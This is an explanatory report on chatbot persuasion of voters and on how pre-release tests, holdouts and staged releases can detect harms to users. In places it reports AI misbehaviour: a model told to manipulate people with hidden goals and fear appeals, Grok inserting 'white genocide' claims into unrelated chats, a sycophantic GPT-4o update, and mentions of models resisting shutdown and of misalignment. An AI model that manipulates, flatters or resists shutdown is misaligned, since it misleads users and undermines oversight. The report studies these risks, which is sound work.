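The formula can also be wrong if the people who start conversations are unusually hard to persuade. Suppose half of voters follow politics closely, and 9 percent of them start a conversation. Of those who do, 4 percent would change their vote. In the other half, 1 percent start a conversation, and 16 percent of those would change their vote. The averages across the two halves are 5 and 10 percent, as in the example, and multiplying them gives 0.5 percent of all voters changing their vote, before the later losses. The correct figure is 0.26 percent.

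### What older campaigns achieved

Campaigns had trouble persuading voters long before chatbots. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments and added nine of their own. In both sets, the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. That average can include exceptions. Their summary of the research describes how Working America, a canvassing organization, ran early experiments to find persuadable voters. In one state, targeting those voters produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition.

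Some campaigners object that field experiments test too little contact to have an effect. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested much more. During the 2020 US presidential campaign, the organization Acronym spent $8.9 million on online ads against Donald Trump in five closely contested states. Over eight months, people in the treatment group saw an average of 754 ads each, while a randomly chosen control group saw none of them.

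Overall turnout changed by −0.06 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people likely to favour Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 among those likely to favour Trump, a small but statistically significant difference. Aggarwal and colleagues could observe whether people voted but not for whom, so the experiment can't rule out that the ads changed some votes.

Unlike these ads, chatbots can answer objections and provide much more information. They may also be cheaper than traditional campaigning. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that, including the cost of reaching people, chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. It still concludes that chatbots weren't yet a substantial threat to democracy, because reaching large numbers of voters was so difficult.

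### Why effects shrink outside academic papers

Like chatbot persuasion, nudges have had larger effects in academic studies than in practice. A nudge is a small change in how people encounter a choice, such as a reminder or a simpler letter. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared published studies of nudges with trials by two of the largest American nudge units, which are teams that test nudges for governments. The units' 126 trials covered 23 million people.

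| | Average effect | Increase relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 8.7 percentage points | 33.4% |
| Nudge units | 1.4 percentage points | 8.0% |

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap, or about 5 of the 7.3 points, to selective publication made worse by low statistical power, rather than to nudges working less well at scale. Differences between the nudges explain most of the rest.

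Selective publication is especially misleading when studies are small. Suppose the true effect of a nudge is 1.4 points and each study has a standard error of 3. An estimate must exceed about 5.9 points to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant positive results, the published average will be about 7.2 points, about five times the true effect. With a standard error of 0.3, almost every study would be significant and the published average would be close to 1.4.

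Selective publication doesn't explain the chatbot persuasion results well. The *Science* experiments were very large, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. Velez and colleagues also found both the large and the small effect within one study, so the difference must come from how the persuasion reached people and what it consisted of.

### Would constant use remove the limit?

One reading of this evidence is that voters' limited attention and competing messages will keep the effects of chatbots small, as they did for canvassing and advertising. Most people don't ask chatbots about politics, and a chatbot that keeps raising the subject may annoy them. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball, and people soon noticed. Voters in important elections also hear many other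 messages. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change, and expect smaller effects on more polarized issues.

The other reading is that assistants remove the limit on exposure that kept campaigns weak. A canvasser has to find someone at home, whereas perhaps a billion people open an assistant every day without any campaign contacting them. If 100 million Americans each had ten conversations a week, and only 0.01 percent of those conversations included a request for a voting recommendation, there would be 100,000 such requests a week. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one voter who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor of Los Angeles. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than the council member Nithya Raman. Someone who asks for such advice may be much easier to influence than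 someone who hears an unwanted argument.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns used chatbots to start text conversations with voters before the midterms. Such a chatbot can hold thousands of conversations a day, though voters can ignore the messages.

The eight-week experiment supports the first reading for now. It gave people a familiar assistant and paid them to use it often, and the effect was still small. But an effect of 1 percentage point on everyone would amount to 10,000 votes in the invented electorate of a million, or 25 times the gain in the example. The margin of error runs from a loss of 16,000 votes to a gain of 37,000, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect large enough to decide many close elections.

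The study also tested a restrained form of persuasion. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, telling it to mention basic income at most once in a relevant conversation. A company could also train its assistant to change opinions, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, or influence users on many subjects. Rival campaigns might not cancel this influence if they lacked comparable access to the same users.

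However, greater exposure alone may not be enough to change opinions more. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasive mentions got 2.4 times as many as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. If this holds more generally, the larger risk comes from long political conversations that people choose to have with an assistant, and the number of people having them could grow without any change to the assistant.

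## What tests before release can show about an AI system's effects on users

Most of the experiments on loneliness and persuasion studied chatbots that were already in use or that researchers had built themselves. Before the public has used a new model, a company has to decide whether to release it. The company can run automated tests, ask experts to try the model, pay people to take part in a study, or give the model to a small share of users first.

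### What developers and regulators ask for

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company had also developed new evaluations with human participants. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, enough to make severe harm more likely. Google calls this threshold exploratory and doesn't specify how much beliefs must change, or in how many people.

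Google assesses a new model before its first public release. It reassesses a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and Google thinks this could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. An update that made a model more flattering but no more capable, as the GPT-4o update may have done, might not be reassessed.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the human studies behind Google's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. The nine studies included 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, investments and health supplements. About a third of the participants read one-sided information cards. The rest talked to the model for at least five exchanges while it pursued a hidden goal, such as steering them towards a riskier fund. The researchers told the model to use manipulative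 tactics, such as appeals to fear, with half of these people, and for the other half gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

In finance and public policy, people who talked to the model changed their views more often than people who read the cards. The results for health were weaker, and in one comparison the cards worked better. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company can't assume that a result from one country holds in another.

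Counting manipulative tactics in a model's replies turned out to be a poor substitute for measuring their effect on people, though it is convenient because it requires no data from users. In the policy studies, telling the model to manipulate raised the share of replies with such a tactic from 8.8 to 30.3 percent but didn't make people significantly more likely to change their views. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less persuasive than others. The model also used more of these tactics with simulated users than with real ones, so conversations between two models can't simply replace a human study.

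These studies measured people's views and choices right after one conversation. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they invented the charities, funds and supplements, and the bonuses that participants could give up were small. The results show that the model can influence a decision within minutes, but not whether the influence lasts or what effect months of ordinary use would have.

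Before OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned malicious users. In May 2025, after the withdrawal, the company promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B test results were good. It also planned an "alpha" phase for some releases, in which volunteers would try the model and give feedback. Volunteers might notice an odd tone that ratings don't capture, but people who enjoy testing new models are probably not typical users. OpenAI did not publish a minimum length, sample size or follow-up period for any of these tests.

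Companies can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, and the safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign it must assess harmful manipulation, defined as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers. Unintended sycophancy doesn't clearly fit this definition. The code also lists risks to public mental health for companies to consider, but companies decide whether their model poses a serious one.

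Under the Code of Practice, evaluations must have external validity, which a company can demonstrate by documenting how its test conditions differ from real use. The code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. That period covers designing, running and analysing the tests, so participants might still spend only ten minutes with the model.

After release, companies must monitor their models and send regulators an updated risk report on the most capable ones at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, although an unchanged model could still cause harm that emerges slowly. They must also report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to someone's health within 15 days. These deadlines don't start if nobody connects a person's gradual decline to a chatbot.

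| | Length of exposure | Number of people | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's manipulation studies | One conversation of at least five exchanges | 10,101 | Right after the conversation |
| Google's framework | Not specified | Not specified | Monitoring after release, with no set period |
| OpenAI's process in May 2025 | Not published | A "small number" of users in A/B tests | Not published |
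| EU code | Not specified | "Large enough" samples, as one way to show rigour | Monitoring until the model is retired, with no set follow-up of individual users |

### What a small test can exclude

Suppose 1,000 people try a new chatbot and none of them comes to serious harm. If the chatbot seriously harms a share p of its users, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper limit, the highest rate of harm that the clean result doesn't exclude:

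p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 people, the limit is about 0.3 percent. That would be 1.5 million of the 500 million weekly ChatGPT users that OpenAI reported in April 2025.

| People tested, none harmed | Upper limit | Same share of 500 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 15 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.5 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 150,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 15,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 1,500 |

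The number of users harmed could still be zero. But if the chatbot harmed 1 in 10,000 of its 500 million users, or 50,000 people, a test with 1,000 people would have only about a 10 percent chance of including any of them.

The calculation also assumes that the participants resemble the eventual users and that the researchers notice every case. People at high risk may not volunteer, and careful researchers might turn them away. If the harm affects only these people, and they are a tenth as common in the trial as among users, the limit is about ten times higher.

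Some serious harms, such as psychosis, also occur among people who never use a chatbot, so researchers need a comparison group to find out whether the chatbot causes additional cases. Such a comparison can require hundreds of thousands of people per group, as the earlier calculation for ChatGPT showed.

Detecting slow harms takes a long test as well as many participants. Suppose a chatbot harms half of its eventual victims within six months, half of the rest in the next six, and so on. The table shows which rates of harm a test of 1,000 people would rule out if it found no harm.

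| Length of test | Share of eventual cases that have appeared | Upper limit on the share eventually harmed | Same share of 500 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3% | 11% | 57 million |
| 4 weeks | 10% | 3% | 15 million |
| 6 months | 50% | 0.6% | 3 million |
| 1 year | 75% | 0.4% | 2 million |

Testing more people doesn't always make up for a short test. Ten thousand people who use a chatbot for one week and 192 people who use it for a year both provide about 192 years of use. But if a harm can begin only after three months of use, the one-week test will find no cases of it.

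Small tests are better at measuring common effects than rare ones. With 500 people per group, researchers have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.18 standard deviations. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found a drop slightly larger than this in people's satisfaction with their social interactions. A study that finds harm of this size can justify delaying a release, though a model may be unsafe even if a study finds no harm.

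### Longer trials and releases by region

The simplest improvement is to run longer trials. Paying 1,000 people $20 a week for six months would cost $520,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. The delay is a bigger problem than the expense. OpenAI updated GPT-4o about every ten weeks, so it would have replaced the tested version twice by the end of a six-month trial.

A company could avoid part of the delay by giving volunteers each model two months before everyone else and continuing to follow them after the release. A harm that takes four months to develop would then show up among the volunteers when other users had been using the model for only two months.

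These volunteers should know that they would bear the risk first, and someone outside the company should have the power to stop the trial. Stopping at the first clear sign of harm protects the volunteers but leaves the eventual size of the harm unknown. A trial with a thousand scattered volunteers also can't reveal rare harms, or changes that appear only when all of a person's friends use the same model.

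To capture those changes, a company could release a model in randomly chosen regions and compare them with regions that keep the old one. The French counselling experiment did this with labour markets. The main drawback of this approach is lower precision. Suppose a company assigns 40 regions, with 100,000 users each, to two equal groups. If average loneliness varies between regions with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where individuals vary by 1, the smallest effect the company could reliably detect is about 0.09. Assigning the same four million people individually would lower this to about 0.003. Adjusting for each region's earlier loneliness would recover some of the lost precision.

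People in the chosen regions can't all consent, and some who never use the chatbot may be affected through friends who do. People in other regions have to wait for any benefits, including better responses to people in crisis. A regional release also misses effects that cross borders, such as changes in what people post online or in the data used to train later models.

### Keeping some users on an old version

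A lasting holdout can measure the combined effect of many updates, each too small to detect alone. If OpenAI had kept 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's 500 million users on an old version, the holdout would have contained 500,000 people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 350 people in the holdout. By comparing the holdout with everyone else, OpenAI could have detected a difference of about 15 percent in that rate.

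To find out which update caused a change, the company could keep a new group of users on the old version at each release. With five updates a year and groups that last a year, it would have to run and secure about five old versions alongside the current one. It would also need to survey people in each group, since usage records don't show how lonely someone is or how they get on with their family.

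Holdouts are hard to defend when the new version is safer. If OpenAI had kept some users on GPT-4o for a year to measure how much safer GPT-5 was, it would have put some of them at risk. A company could give urgent safety fixes to the holdout group too, but then the comparison would not measure the effect of those fixes.

Both groups would also still have a chatbot, so if every version made people lonelier by the same amount, the holdout would show no difference. People who knew they were stuck on an old version might switch to a competitor's chatbot, so the company would have to either risk losing them or not tell them they were on an old version.

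### Testing the training procedure

Even a year-long trial tests only versions that already exist. Companies keep retraining their chatbots, so they could also test the procedure that produces the next version. For example, a company could repeat the training several times with the same settings, or give user ratings more weight than it plans to use, and test the resulting models. At Meta, tripling the weight on heart reactions made the chatbot's unwanted farewells and its loss of helpfulness much easier to see.

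Repeating training runs matters because their results can differ. If two out of three runs go wrong, as in some of Soubki and colleagues' settings, a company that trains only one model has a one-in-three chance of missing the problem. The formula for small tests also applies to training runs, so eight runs without a problem would rule out only failure rates above about 31 percent.

Repeating the full training of a large model would be extremely expensive. Companies could repeat only the last stage or use smaller models, but a small model may not develop the same problems as a large one. Simulated users would avoid exposing people to a deliberately over-optimized chatbot, though Google's studies found that models behave differently with simulated users than with real ones. This approach also can't cover an objective that the company adopts later.

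Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applies similar reasoning to misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The report argues from Anthropic's experience with adversarially designed training processes that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" in its models. It combines this argument with three other lines of evidence to conclude that such misalignment is very unlikely.

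### Scoring predictions after release

A company could also publish predictions before each release and check them later. One common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a company predicts a 10 percent chance that users will become noticeably more dependent on its chatbot within six months. It scores 0.01 if they don't and 0.81 if they do. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

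The Code of Practice already covers part of this. Companies must estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, and state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold. They must also include a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties such as how accurate similar past assessments were. But the code sets out no procedure for scoring the estimates, and without one nobody can know how accurate past assessments were.

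Comparing a company's predictions with what happened reveals little about how well it predicts rare disasters. Suppose it estimates a 1 percent risk of serious failure for each of ten releases. If the estimate is right, the chance of seeing no failures is 90 percent. If the true risk is 10 percent, that chance is still 35 percent. Predictions of ordinary quantities are more informative because every release provides a result. For example, a company could give a range that it is 80 percent confident will contain the average change in users' loneliness. After 20 releases, about 16 of the ranges should have contained the measured change.

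Predictions are easy to make, but checking them requires a holdout or another long study. Companies also have a reason to keep their predictions vague, since a written estimate of harm could be used against them in court. If a company releases a model despite predicting a 10 percent risk that users will grow dependent, people might object that they never agreed to that risk. Scoring predictions also can't cover problems nobody thought to predict, such as Meta's farewells.

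### What outside reviewers think of the evidence

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that tests before release don't reliably predict a system's risks in real use. Georgetown Law judged that OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update too early, pointing out that the company had instructed the model in its own guidelines not to be sycophantic.

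A more detailed review concerns misalignment rather than effects on users. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

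Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

A conclusion about users can also be right for a reason that may soon disappear. In May 2025, OpenAI noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A 2024 study that found little emotional dependence might have been correct only because few people used chatbots this way. Its result could become outdated even if the model stayed the same.

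### Is release the only informative test?

Some people argue that a company can learn how a system affects its users only by releasing it in stages and monitoring what happens. No trial includes hundreds of millions of people who choose for themselves when and why to use a chatbot. OpenAI made a similar argument after the GPT-4o rollback, and the Code of Practice lists expanding access gradually, based on monitoring, as an example of a safety measure.

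Critics reply that a staged release is still an experiment on people who haven't agreed to take part. Monitoring can also miss harms that users don't complain about. Some effects may outlast the system that caused them. Restoring an earlier model can't undo a decision someone has made on a chatbot's advice, and withdrawing a model can hurt people who have grown attached to it.

The critics are right about most releases so far, but their objections apply less when a company designs a release as an experiment. The company would choose the early users at random, keep a comparison group, look for harm as well as approval, and wait long enough at each stage for slow effects to appear.

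How long a company waits before expanding a release matters most. If it starts with 0.1 percent of users and doubles the share every week, everyone has the new model after ten weeks, before a harm that takes three months to develop would appear. If that harm affects 1 in 10,000 people, it would reach 50,000 of 500 million users. If the company had stayed at 0.1 percent for four months, the harm would have reached about 50 people. The company could then have stopped the release, provided that it was looking for such cases and could distinguish them from harm that would have happened anyway.
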